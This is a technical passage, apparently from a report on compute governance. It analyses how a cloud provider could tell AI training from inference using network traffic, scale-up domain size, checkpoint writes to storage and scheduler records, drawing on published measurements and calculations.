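In practice, prefill servers often switch which decode server they send to. Yoon and Yu examined a production trace from Alibaba in which the least busy decode server in a group changed from one five-minute window to the next 42% of the time. A scheduler that sends each request to the least busy server would therefore keep switching destinations. Some systems send the cache layer by layer during prefill, and others wait until prefill ends. In one Alibaba application, the average transfer took about 1.1 times as long as the prefill.

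How much traffic this adds depends on the model. *Prefill-as-a-Service* measured how fast one server with eight H200 GPUs produces KV cache from 32,000-token prompts. Two models with conventional attention, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B, produced 60 and 33 Gb/s. Four newer hybrid models, in which most layers keep a small fixed-size summary instead of a cache that grows with the prompt, produced 2.6 to 8.3 Gb/s. A server in the reference training run averages about 450 Gb/s, so by this measure serving generates far less traffic than training.

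The volume also doesn't reliably indicate the size of the model. Moonshot's internal hybrid model has a trillion parameters, but its cache for a 128,000-token prompt is about 2.4 GB. The 70-billion-parameter model would need about 43 GB for the same length.

AI agents, which call tools many times during long tasks, push the traffic volume back up. Each turn adds a little text to a long history. In a trace of coding agents that Yoon and Yu used, the median turn had 66,700 tokens of context, of which only 1,100 were new. The prefill server already has the cache for the rest, so it computes little. But if the scheduler chooses a decode server that doesn't hold the history, the entire cache has to cross the network.

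For these turns, Yoon and Yu calculate that each H100 serving a 70-billion-parameter model has to send a median of 28.6 GB/s to keep pace with prefill. That is about four times the average rate per card in the reference run, but it applies only while such a turn is in progress. The share transferred also varies. In tests of the open-source platform llm-d, about half of the cache reached the decode servers by transfer. In a modelled system that tried to keep each session on the same decode server, 7.6% of turns still needed a transfer.

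Some systems that separate prefill from decode never send this traffic through the data center's switches. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) tested the two phases on separate halves of one eight-GPU server, and *ISER-MoE* (2026) tested them within one 72-GPU rack. *SmartGen* (2026) notes that ordinary cloud servers usually have limited network bandwidth, which gives their renters another reason to keep both phases together.

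Other systems may run prefill and decode in separate data centers. Moonshot modelled serving its hybrid model with a 32-GPU prefill cluster that sends caches to a decode cluster elsewhere at an average of 13 Gb/s. A provider hosting only the prefill cluster would see heavy outbound traffic for so few machines.

### KV caches in shared storage

While an agent waits for a tool or a person between turns, its KV cache takes up valuable accelerator memory. Operators increasingly move these caches to shared storage. When the session resumes, any prefill server can load the cache instead of recomputing it.

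*DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied cache loading at DeepSeek. The longest coding traces averaged 157 turns per task, with 32,700 tokens of context and 429 new tokens per turn, so the system could reuse the cache for 98.7% of the context. On the 70-billion-parameter model, an average turn would read nearly 11 GB of cache from storage to process less than 2 KB of new text. DeepSeek's models compress the cache, but loading it was still the bottleneck. The prefill servers' storage network cards ran at their limit, while the decode servers' cards had capacity to spare.

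DualPath uses that spare capacity by also loading caches into the decode servers and passing them to the prefill servers over the RDMA network. Some KV cache therefore travels from decode to prefill, the reverse of the usual direction. The decode servers also write the cache of newly generated text back to storage in blocks, for example every 64 tokens.

Heavy, continual reading from storage is therefore a sign of agent serving rather than training, for which the whole reference cluster reads less than 7 MB of text a second. Wu and colleagues configured their switches to reserve about 99% of the bandwidth for the model's own communication and let KV-cache traffic use whatever was idle. A customer renting a cluster would have to ask the provider for such a configuration, which may give the provider another hint.

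Shared storage increases total traffic because servers send each cache to the store and later read it back. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) discusses an alternative, a memory pool that the servers in a rack can read directly. If operators widely adopted such pools, much of the KV-cache traffic would disappear from the switched network.

### Mixture-of-experts models on many servers

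Large mixture-of-experts models produce a different kind of traffic because the model spans several servers. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would not fit in the 640 GB of accelerator memory in one of DeepSeek's eight-GPU servers, even at one byte each. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the smallest prefill unit is four servers with 32 GPUs in total. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the decode unit as 18 servers with 144 GPUs in total.

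The all-to-all exchanges that send tokens to their experts and back therefore run across the whole unit. In a 144-GPU unit, about 95% of the GPUs that each GPU exchanges data with are in other servers. The exchanges repeat for every token the model generates.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives an example in which every GPU processes 32 tokens at a time. Each layer needs two all-to-all exchanges of about 121 microseconds each, so 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds of communication per generated token. At the full speed of a 400 Gb/s card, each exchange moves about 6 MB, and all 61 layers together move about 740 MB.

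If the service generated 20 tokens a second for each user, the slowest rate that Wu and colleagues accepted in their tests, each card would send about 118 Gb/s on average, roughly twice the average of the reference pretraining run. This calculation is idealized, and the real figure depends on batch size and how much the software compresses the data. But it shows that a provider can't assume the cluster with more network traffic is the one doing the training.

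Inference traffic differs from the reference run's much more in timing than in volume. Wu and colleagues describe inference exchanges as bursts lasting less than a millisecond. A counter read once a second averages over thousands of these bursts and shows a nearly steady level, but it would show the reference run's traffic rising and falling every five seconds.

### What still separates serving from training

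The four most useful differences between serving and training traffic are the daily cycle, the direction of the traffic, how synchronized it is across the cluster, and the data exchanged with systems outside the cluster. None of these distinguishes the two in every case.

The load on online serving follows user demand. The best evidence is *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed six months of records from an Alibaba cluster with 155,410 GPUs. GPU utilization in online inference rose and fell with the time of day, while GPUs used for training stayed busy around the clock.

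The data from Li and colleagues support a daily cycle in network traffic only indirectly, since they measured the GPUs and not the network. Most of the online inference came from recommender models, and the trace leaves out the pretraining of the largest models, which usually runs on dedicated clusters. Customers also requested more GPUs during the day for both training and online inference, so a provider that looks only at allocation records could see a daily cycle in both. A service with users around the world would have a weaker cycle.

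Traffic direction helps distinguish inference from training for KV-cache transfers and for models split by pipeline parallelism. Training sends equal amounts of data both ways across each pipeline boundary. Inference has no backward pass, so activations only go forward, and only the few bytes that identify each generated token come back. Direction doesn't help with mixture-of-experts traffic, which flows both ways in both serving and training, and systems like DualPath make it a still weaker signal.

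Synchronized traffic is harder to imitate. In the reference run, all 2,048 network cards become busy within moments of each other. In serving, the GPUs within an expert group work in step, but separate groups don't need to, so the largest synchronized group at DeepSeek would be 144 GPUs. To see this difference, the provider has to compare ports second by second, because over several hours the traffic on all serving machines rises and falls together with demand.

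Serving a model also requires steady traffic to and from its users. *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025), an expired draft for an internet standards body, notes that inference inherently uses the internet, while centralized training doesn't need to. If each of the reference cluster's 256 servers generated 10,000 tokens a second, an assumed but plausible rate, and each token carried 200 bytes of overhead, the cluster would send out about 4 Gb/s. That is small compared with its RDMA traffic but easy to see on the front-end network.

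A served model can receive more data than it sends, because many chat interfaces require the client to resend the whole conversation at each turn. With the agent traces in DualPath, that would mean about 130 KB coming in and about 35 KB going out per turn, since the model generated only 176 tokens on average. A training run that streams its dataset from elsewhere also receives data, but very little.

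GPU location can also help distinguish serving from pretraining. *ServeGen* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio, which hosts models for customers, uses on the order of 10,000 GPUs across dozens of regions and zones. By contrast, synchronous pretraining of a single model normally needs its GPUs on one fast network.

### Bulk inference without users

A model can also generate text in bulk, with no user waiting for an answer. Developers use this process, usually called offline inference, to test models on large sets of questions and to produce synthetic data, which is model-written text used to train other models. Offline inference made up 21.6% of the workload in the Alibaba cluster, slightly more than training, and nearly all of it used generative models.

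Two of the four differences don't apply to offline inference. It has no daily cycle, because the operator can keep every GPU fully loaded day and night. Li and colleagues found that utilization fell sharply at weekends, but they measured the combined jobs of many departments. A single month-long job might show no weekly cycle either.

Internet traffic also nearly disappears. If the reference cluster generated 10,000 tokens a second per server and saved them as plain text, it would write about 10 MB a second to storage inside the data center. The pretraining run would read about 7 MB a second. The two jobs have similar internet traffic, and their storage traffic differs mainly in whether the job writes or reads text.

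If every replica fits in one server, bulk inference is still easy to distinguish from synchronous pretraining, because the RDMA network carries almost no traffic. Small training jobs can also stay inside single servers, though, so a quiet network doesn't prove that a job is inference. If the operator separates prefill from decode, the transfers between them are irregular even without users. Wu and colleagues started up to 1,024 agents at once in their offline tests, but agents soon fall out of sync because their histories differ and their answers vary in length.

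The most difficult inference workload to identify is a large mixture-of-experts model that generates text in bulk. Its decode groups run with full batches and exchange data continuously, so counters read every minute can show steady, high traffic for weeks, much like pretraining. Counters read every second would help distinguish the two if the training run has a visible five-second rhythm, but that rhythm is weaker when the run spreads out its gradient exchange.

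Flow records may then be more useful than timing, because they show which servers exchange data. In the reference run, all 256 servers exchange gradients through fixed groups that span the whole job. In bulk inference with DeepSeek's layout, dense two-way traffic stays within groups of 4 or 18 servers, and the traffic between groups is mainly KV caches. Many separate 18-server training jobs would also produce small groups, so the provider would still have to look for a training rhythm inside each group.

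The priority at which customers buy capacity can help a provider tell training from offline inference without network data. In the Alibaba cluster, 98.6% of offline inference ran at low priority, which is cheaper but lets the scheduler interrupt the work at any time, while 94.1% of training ran at high priority. Interrupting one offline inference server has little effect because the others can keep working, whereas losing one server stops an entire synchronous training run.

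## Traffic that stays inside the server or rack

The calculations so far assume servers with eight accelerators, where most of the traffic stays inside the server. In the reference run, each H100 sends about 300 GB per step to its neighbours over NVLink and 35 GB through its network card, so about a tenth of the bytes cross the provider's switches. That fraction is smaller in newer systems, which extend the fast private interconnect to a whole rack.

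### NVLink and the growing scale-up domain

NVLink connects GPUs directly to one another, bypassing the servers' processors and network cards. Switch chips called NVSwitch join the links, so every GPU in the domain can exchange data with every other at full speed. NVIDIA lists NVLink's bandwidth per GPU as 900 GB/s for the H100's generation, 1,800 GB/s for the next one (Blackwell) and 3,600 GB/s for the newest (Rubin). These figures add both directions together, while network card speeds usually count only one. The table gives NVLink and network card speeds in one direction, per accelerator.

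| System | Accelerators in the domain | NVLink | Network card |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 450 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| GB300 NVL72 rack (Blackwell) | 72 | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | 1,800 GB/s | 200 GB/s |

The network speeds of the two racks come from StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* and from NVIDIA. In all three systems, NVLink is nine times as fast as the network card, but the number of accelerators sharing NVLink rose from 8 to 72.

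NVIDIA plans much larger domains. The Decoder reported from the company's 2026 conference that its new Kyber rack will hold 144 GPUs in one NVLink domain, and that eight of these racks will form a domain of 1,152. SemiAnalysis (2026) describes this system and a smaller one with 576 GPUs as multi-rack designs that use optical links. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote*, the 1,152-GPU version is part of a chip generation due in 2028. The names can mislead. heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) notes that in 2025 NVIDIA used "NVL576" for a rack of 144 GPUs with four chips each.

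Other companies are also building larger domains. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026), a study of training on NVL72 racks, lists AMD's Helios, Google's TPU pods and Amazon's Trn2 UltraServers among systems with tens to thousands of accelerators in one domain.

### What engineers keep inside the domain

Developers put tensor parallelism inside the domain first because a network card can take longer than the whole step to carry tensor-parallel traffic, as in the reference run. In *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) calculate that eight accelerators jointly processing 8,192 tokens with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would each send about 470 MB in every all-reduce.

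Pipeline parallelism tolerates the slower network better than tensor parallelism because it sends data less often. In the same example, an accelerator sends 268 MB once per block of layers instead of twice per layer. Tarraga-Moreno, Escudero-Sahuquillo and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Intra-Node Communication in HPC Systems and Datacenters*, likewise conclude that tensor parallelism works best within one server, while pipeline parallelism can span several.

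The all-to-all exchanges of mixture-of-experts models can also stay inside a rack. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with expert groups of 64 accelerators, which Xu and colleagues note were spread over eight servers. Each accelerator therefore shared a server with only 7 of the 63 others in its group, and most of the expert traffic crossed the switches. The same group would fit inside an NVL72 rack, and the provider's switches would then carry none of the expert traffic. *Mixture-of-Kittens* presents software built for this arrangement. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, uses it in production training on 512 GPUs across several racks, where it raised throughput per GPU by 41%.

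When these exchanges stay inside a domain, the network switches mainly carry the gradient exchange between domains, plus any pipeline transfers that cross domains.

### The larger the domain, the less traffic outside

Training software can exchange gradients in stages. The accelerators in each domain first add up their gradients over NVLink, then the domains exchange the partial sums over the network, and finally each domain distributes the result internally. If every domain holds at least one full copy of the model, each accelerator sends

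2 × (m − 1)/m × P × s / n bytes

over the network per step, where m is the number of domains and n the number of accelerators in each. For the reference run's 256 servers of eight, this gives the familiar 35 GB. For 28 racks of 72, which is nearly the same number of accelerators, it gives 3.75 GB.

NVLink now carries some of the gradient exchange as well as the tensor-parallel traffic, so the network's share of all bytes sent falls from about 10% to about 1%. With a GB300 rack's faster network cards, the gradient burst would last about 0.04 seconds instead of 0.7. If the step still took 5 seconds, a counter read every 60 seconds would show the cards averaging less than 1% of their capacity. Faster chips would shorten the step and raise that figure, but probably not by enough to make the job stand out.

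Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026), in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, use the same relationship in a model of how long a training step takes. Communication over the network takes

Q / (n × B) seconds

where Q is the amount of data a domain has to exchange with the others and B is the speed of one network card. Doubling the domain halves this time because twice as many cards share the work.

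The model also includes a drawback of larger domains. Accelerators doing identical work reach the same exchange at slightly different times, so the early ones have to wait. In an eight-GPU server, GPUs could spend nearly 40% of their tensor-parallel communication time waiting, and the model predicts that the wait grows with domain size. For a 70-billion-parameter model and the largest switch capacity simulated, the best domain had 56 GPUs, but it would have had 96 without the waiting time. These results come from simulation, and NVIDIA is planning far larger domains, but they suggest that a developer may not use a whole domain for one tightly connected group.

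The waiting is another reason communication time is a poor guide to the amount of data sent. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) found that communication took less than about 10% of running time on eight-GPU A100 servers, but up to 41–58% in some configurations on an NVL72 rack.

Port counters can also understate how much data a job needs to exchange. Data from another server has to cross the receiving server's internal network to reach the destination accelerator. Tarraga-Moreno and colleagues simulated clusters of 256 and 1,024 accelerators and found that heavy internal traffic can delay data arriving from outside. A provider might then record low network use for a job that was waiting to send more.

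### Two jobs measured at both levels

Konishi and colleagues also recorded traffic inside the servers for the 64-server and 32-server jobs on SAKURAONE. They found the moment when a network port was busiest and looked up other readings from the same server, including traffic over PCIe, which connects a GPU to its network card. All figures are in GB/s and add up both directions.

| | 64-server job | 32-server job |
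|---|---|---|
| NVLink, average per GPU | 502.0 | 114.5 |
| PCIe, average per GPU | 74.5 | 17.4 |
| Busiest network port | 22.6 | 18.9 |

The port figures are averages over about 60 seconds, while the NVLink and PCIe figures come from a single sample taken within two seconds of the peak. Without adjusting for that difference, each GPU's NVLink carried 22 times as much traffic as the busiest port in the larger job and six times as much in the smaller one.

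Data for other servers passes over PCIe on its way to the network card, so PCIe and port traffic should be similar. In the 32-server job, PCIe carried 17.4 GB/s and the eight ports averaged about 16 GB/s. In the 64-server job, PCIe carried more than three times as much as the ports, probably because the PCIe sample caught a burst that the 60-second average smoothed out.

Comparing NVLink with PCIe avoids the problem because both readings come from the same sample. The ratio is 6.7 in the larger job and 6.6 in the smaller one, which would put about 87% of the traffic on NVLink in both. PCIe also carries data between the GPUs and the server's main processors, so NVLink's real share may be somewhat higher. The reference run's calculated share is about 90%.

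That agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one server per job at one moment, and Konishi and colleagues do not report how these jobs divided their models. The snapshot supports the claim that most traffic stays inside the server, though it can't establish the share for a whole job, let alone for training in general.

In the same measurements, Konishi and colleagues could not assign the switch counter totals for a group of switches to individual jobs. A six-server job sharing those switches inflated the figures for the 32-server job. A provider needs records for each port, matched to the customer who held the server at the time.

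### Jobs that fit inside one rack

A training job that fits inside one domain sends no gradients over the network. Xu and colleagues estimate that training needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which covers the weights, gradients and optimizer state but not the activations. They assume software can use 80% of each accelerator's memory.

A 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.1 TB by this estimate, which takes 18 H100s or eight of NVIDIA's B200s, the Blackwell GPU with 180 GB. In the reference run, each replica fits on eight H100s only if the optimizer's records are split among the replicas, as in the simpler forms of ZeRO. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 needs 6.5 TB, which takes 102 H100s or 45 B200s. A rack of 72 such Blackwell GPUs has 13 TB of memory, and a Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. Either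 rack could hold the larger model's training state with room for activations.

Speed is the tighter limit. The B200's peak is 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, a little over twice the H100's. At the same efficiency, a rack of 72 B200s would need just over a year to complete the 30-day reference run. Xu and colleagues estimate that training the 405-billion-parameter model in 60 days would take about 8,100 B200s, so one rack would need more than 18 years.

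Nobody would pretrain a large model within a single server or rack today, but fine-tuning can fit in one. A full fine-tuning run on 1% of the reference run's data would take a Blackwell rack about four days, and LoRA runs often fit in a single server. The provider's network switches would record data loading and checkpoint saves but none of the exchanges between accelerators. From this traffic alone, a fine-tuning job would look much like inference.

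The planned 1,152-GPU domain would remove this protection for much larger runs. Even with GPUs no faster than the B200, it could complete the reference run in about 23 days without sending any gradients over the network. At 40% of peak speed, those GPUs would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in less than four months. The planned GPUs are newer and should take less time.

### Reading traffic inside the domain

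Konishi and colleagues read the counters for this traffic with NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which records NVLink and PCIe throughput for each GPU. They could do so because SAKURA internet operates SAKURAONE as a managed cluster and runs its own monitoring on it.

DCGM runs on the server, so a provider can use it in a managed service but can't rely on it in a bare-metal rental, where the customer can stop it or decline to install it. The provider could make the readings a condition of the rental, but they would still come from software on a machine the customer controls.

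In an NVL72 rack, the NVLink switches sit in their own trays, separate from the servers that run the customer's code. A provider that keeps control of those trays might be able to read traffic counts from them without touching the customer's servers. It is unclear whether providers do this for bare-metal customers.

NVLink counters would also need careful interpretation, because the same job can produce quite different totals depending on a setting in the communication library. NVSwitch chips can add up tensors themselves, so each GPU can send its tensor once and receive the sum. In a ring all-reduce among eight GPUs, each GPU instead sends 1.75 times the size of its tensor.

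Inspectors who don't trust the operator's readings would need network taps, which are separate devices that copy the data passing between machines. Baker and colleagues write that tapping the links between individual chips would cover nearly everything but be very difficult. NVLink is proprietary and carries terabytes a second, and manufacturers package AI chips together with their memory, so installing the taps would mean replacing or modifying some of the most advanced hardware in the system.

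Taps between servers handle lower speeds, on the order of 100 GB/s, and connect to more modular equipment with more open specifications. Even at that speed, the data would fill a 1 TB drive in about ten seconds, so the taps would have to sample it or process it as it arrives. If the traffic were encrypted, inspectors would need the keys to read its contents.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these outer taps cover less of the communication, and suggest that they may serve mainly to support other checks, such as rerunning parts of a declared job. With larger domains, the outer taps would capture even less. By the calculation above, taps between eight-GPU servers would capture about a tenth of the reference run's traffic, and taps between NVL72 racks about a hundredth.

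## Checkpoint writes seen from the storage system

A training run can keep most of its traffic inside a server or rack, but it still has to save checkpoints, usually to shared storage. Without them, a single failed accelerator could force the run to start over. If the provider runs that storage, the storage system's counters record every save, even from a job that never uses the RDMA network.

### What a checkpoint holds

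The weights alone are not enough to continue a run. Most developers of large models use Adam or one of its variants, which keep two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Adam divides the first by the square root of the second, so a weight with persistently large gradients doesn't take oversized steps. The checkpoint includes both averages because a run that lost them would have to rebuild them and might become unstable in the meantime. It also contains the step number, the learning rate schedule and the position in the dataset, which take up almost no space.

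With one weight and two averages at four bytes each, the size is

P × 12 bytes

This gives 840 GB for the reference run, the same figure that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for a 70-billion-parameter model.

Real checkpoints are often slightly larger. MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, uses 105 GB for 8 billion parameters and 912 GB for 70 billion, or about 13 bytes per parameter. The model itself takes up only 15 GB of the smaller checkpoint, at two bytes per weight. The other 90 GB probably includes the two averages and a second, more precise copy of the weights, which would bring the total to 14 bytes per parameter. That total matches the figures almost exactly if MLCommons counts a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports checkpoints of about 1.3 TB each, or 12.7 bytes per parameter, in a real pretraining run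 of a 102-billion-parameter model.

The number of accelerators doesn't affect the size of a checkpoint. The reference run's 256 replicas hold identical weights, so the job saves 840 GB once. If the servers share the writing equally, each sends 3.3 GB.

Inference keeps no optimizer averages and never changes its weights, so it has nothing to save. When a server fails, its replacement loads the same weights file, which at two bytes per weight is a sixth the size of the training checkpoint.

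### How often a run saves

Saving too often wastes time on writing, while saving too rarely loses work when something breaks. Let δ be the time that each save holds up training, M the mean time between failures and T the interval between saves. Saving takes a fraction δ/T of the run. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so it destroys T/2 of work once every M, a fraction T/(2M). The sum of the two is smallest when

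T = √(2 × δ × M)

Young derived this formula in 1974. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) recounts that Daly later refined it to include recovery time. If a write pauses training for 60 seconds and something fails every 3 hours, the best interval is about 19 minutes. Saving and lost work then each take up about 5% of the run.

A failure every 3 hours is realistic for a very large run. MLCommons cites 419 failures in 54 days when Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 accelerators. If the failure rate is proportional to the number of chips, the reference run would have about one failure a day, and the best checkpoint interval with a 60-second write would be 54 minutes.

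That is close to some published intervals. For SAKURAONE, Konishi and colleagues planned for hourly checkpoints from a 70-billion-parameter run on 256 GPUs. They expected several terabytes per save, more than the size rule gives, so the plan may include a safety margin. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) independently derives the same square-root formula, then sets a 48-minute interval for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model.

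Other developers depart from the formula. In Lablup's run, each save held up training for about 18 seconds and a failure came every 56 hours, so the best interval was 45 minutes. The run saved every 133.5 minutes in its main phase. It lost about 2.2% of the training time instead of 1.3%, so the operators had little reason to follow the formula exactly. A provider can therefore expect intervals from minutes to a few hours, but can't calculate the exact interval from the size of the cluster.

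Most large runs now save asynchronously, which makes δ much shorter than the write. The accelerators copy their state to the servers' main memory and resume training while the servers send the data to storage in the background. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), the pause typically lasts seconds and the background write takes several minutes. With a 5-second pause and a failure every 3 hours, the formula gives an interval of only 5.5 minutes, so storage speed may limit how often the run can save. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a pipeline, with a separate save frequency for each training stage.

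### The pattern in storage records

Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, published the most detailed measurements. For 55 days in late 2025, it monitored a cluster of 63 servers, each with eight B200 GPUs, while 60 of them trained a 102-billion-parameter model. It counted a checkpoint whenever the servers together wrote more than 20 GB a second to shared storage. Using readings taken every 30 seconds, it found 523 checkpoints without opening any files.

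The saves came at regular intervals, with a standard deviation of 5.4 minutes in the main phase. When the developers lengthened the training sequences from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, each step took longer and the interval grew to 199 minutes, as expected if the software saves after a fixed number of steps. The interval fell to 81.5 minutes when they lengthened the sequences again. A change in the interval can therefore also show that a run has entered a new phase.

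Each save was also nearly the same size and involved most of the servers. In 88% of the 406 bursts that Lablup examined closely, at least 50 servers were writing at once, but 48 servers sent about 26 GB each and the other 12 about 2 GB.

Between saves there was almost no storage traffic, because the servers had copied their training data into main memory at the start. Reads made up most of the traffic only after a restart, when loading took a median of 31 minutes at an average of about 150 GB a second. In one recorded start, each server read about 200 GB, for a total of 12 TB, nine times the size of a checkpoint. The total was so large because it included training data, and probably also because each of the six replicas needed its own copy of the model.

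Training software often keeps only the latest few checkpoints, with an occasional permanent one, so a deletion of the same size follows each save. The policy appears to have been looser in Lablup's data, where the 523 saves wrote about 680 TB but stored data grew by only 510 TB. The operators must therefore have deleted at least 170 TB and kept most of the rest.

Lablup knew what the cluster was running and could set its threshold accordingly. Lockwood (2025), in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, was in a position closer to the cloud provider's, because his employer, VAST Data, makes storage systems for AI clouds and can't observe the GPU servers that use them. He analysed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 training runs of more than 1,024 GPUs each, on 18 clusters at AI cloud providers.

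Lockwood used clustering, which groups similar items, to assign checkpoints to runs. He then divided each group's typical checkpoint size by 14 bytes to estimate the number of parameters, with an error of about 15%. The models ranged from 45 billion to over a trillion parameters. One run, with 800 billion parameters, saved a checkpoint every 40 minutes, and each checkpoint took 3.6 minutes to arrive. Lockwood doesn't compare these estimates with the customers' own records. He studied only large training runs, so we can't tell from his results how often another workload would look like one.

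Counting bytes is a much better way to detect checkpoint writes than counting file operations. *Benchmarking Storage Systems for Machine Learning Workloads Using NIO Bench* (2026) traced some small training runs and found only 6 to 12 file operations a second during saves, but bursts of 2 to 3.5 GB a second.

### What inference reads and writes

An inference server reads its weights when it starts, and then makes little use of storage unless it also keeps KV caches there. When demand rises, the operator starts more servers, and each one reads the same weights file. Gossman, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns*, point out that a service with more models than its accelerators can hold has to load models repeatedly. Sixty inference servers starting together could look like a training restart, but a restarted training job reads files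 it wrote itself, often within the last few hours.

Checkpoints also help distinguish pretraining from bulk inference, which writes text at a low, steady rate. On the reference cluster, hourly checkpoints would each arrive in a short burst and average 233 MB a second over the hour, more than 20 times the rate of bulk inference.

KV caches weaken the contrast. Operators now store so much KV-cache data that MLCommons added a KV-cache test to its storage benchmark alongside the checkpointing test, according to StorageNewsletter's *MLCommons Releases New MLPerf Storage v3.0 Benchmark Results*. Deduplication, which avoids storing the same data twice, doesn't eliminate KV-cache writes. *Characterizing Predictability-Latency Trade-offs of KV-Cache SSD Offloading in LMCache* (2026) found that it helped most when requests were exact repeats, while more realistic workloads still wrote gigabytes.

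A provider can still tell training from inference by the ratio of reads to writes. In the DeepSeek agent traces, an average turn reads about 50 times as much KV cache as it adds, while a training job writes hundreds of checkpoints and reads one back only after a failure. KV-cache traffic also has no fixed size or interval, because it follows users' requests.

Much of this cache traffic may never reach the provider's storage system, because operators often put the caches on disks inside the servers. In tests, *Tutti* (2026) found that even with two local disks, GPUs spent more than 70% of the response time waiting for the cache, and that recomputing it could be faster.

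### Checkpoints that are harder to recognize

Asynchronous saving makes a checkpoint harder to detect from the accelerator's counters than from the storage system. In Lablup's run, GPU activity dipped at every save. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that asynchronous saves on the Swiss supercomputer Alps slowed training only slightly during the background writes. *GoCkpt* (2025) shortens the pause further by spreading the copy to main memory over several training steps. The same bytes still have to reach storage, in a longer burst at a lower rate.

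Local copies affect the storage records more. Lockwood infers from his data that developers save often to disks inside the servers and copy only some of those checkpoints to shared storage. This may be why the intervals he observed are much longer than planners expect. MLCommons recommends about 20 checkpoints between failures, which is one every 9.3 minutes on 16,000 accelerators. The local copy usually survives a failure, since only about 5% of failures in a study by Meta's Llama team destroyed a whole server. Each server in SAKURAONE has about 30 TB of local disk, enough for 36 of the reference run's checkpoints.

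Some newer systems also keep checkpoint copies in memory. *TierCheck* (2026) keeps one copy in the server's own memory, another in a different server's memory and a third in storage. Between occasional full checkpoints, it saves only the changes. After a software failure, it reloaded the full checkpoint from local memory in about 5 seconds. A run that recovers this way does not make the large read from storage that would reveal a restart.

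*Leto* (2026) recovers from many failures without loading a checkpoint, using the model state still on the working hardware. Only the failures that Leto can't repair then count in the interval formula. If Leto repairs three quarters of all failures, the average time between the remaining ones is four times as long, and the best checkpoint interval doubles.

Other methods change the size of each save. *BitSnap* (2025) shrinks checkpoints by dropping some values and storing others with fewer bits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts an incremental save, which contains only what has changed, at 5 to 20 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 840 GB for a full save. But Adam changes nearly every weight at every step of ordinary pretraining, so an incremental save can be that small only if the software also compresses the differences. *LayerCheck* (2026) adapts its saves layer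 by layer during post-training, so successive saves may differ in size.

The customer's software also determines how the data is divided into files. Gossman and colleagues explain that DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, writes hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint, from a few megabytes to several gigabytes each. TorchSnapshot cuts large tensors into 512 MB pieces by default. No single file would be close to 840 GB, so the provider has to add up everything one customer's servers write within a few minutes. A customer can bypass the provider's storage system by running storage software on the rented servers' own disks.

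Even then, the customer may want a copy somewhere else. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model trained on a rented server. The developers copied the latest checkpoint, about 33 GB, to their own machine about every two hours, and each copy took 30 to 70 minutes. A provider with no access to the server's disks would still have recorded large outbound transfers at regular intervals.

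Scientific simulations can produce the same timing as pretraining, because they also save their state at regular intervals. Gossman and colleagues write that the data volumes are comparable to those of AI training. But scientific software usually gathers its data into one large block per process, while AI software leaves it in many pieces of very different sizes. Customers can change this file layout too, so traffic between the servers is a useful second check. Many simulations exchange data mainly between machines that handle neighbouring regions of space, and have no gradient exchange across the whole job.

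### What encryption hides

If a customer encrypts checkpoints before they leave the rented servers, the provider can't read the weights or tell them apart from the optimizer's averages. Encrypting the file names also hides the step numbers they often contain. But standard encryption hardly changes the data's size or arrival time. Lablup's method needs only byte counts and times, so it would work equally well on encrypted files. To hide the size, the customer would have to pad the data. Rounding the reference run's checkpoints up to a terabyte, for example, would add 160 GB to each write.

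## Scheduler records: job size, duration and restarts

A provider that runs the scheduler has a record of every job, even one that keeps its traffic inside a server and its checkpoints on local disks. The number of machines, the duration and how the job ended often narrow down the kind of work.

### Why synchronous training starts and stops as one job

Gang scheduling starts all the parts of a job together or not at all. Synchronous training needs it because every accelerator takes part in every step. If the reference run started with 255 of its 256 servers, the first gradient exchange would wait for the missing one, and 2,040 H100s would sit idle. A scheduler that handed out machines one by one could also leave two jobs each holding half a cluster and waiting for the other half.

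A failure in the middle of a run has the same effect. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analysed 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s in total. On these clusters, one failed task can force the scheduler to allocate the whole job again. The job's other accelerators may not detect the failure for several minutes, because PyTorch, a widely used training framework, reports a timeout only after a collective operation has gone unfinished for that long. Network traffic can therefore stop minutes before the log shows the job ending.

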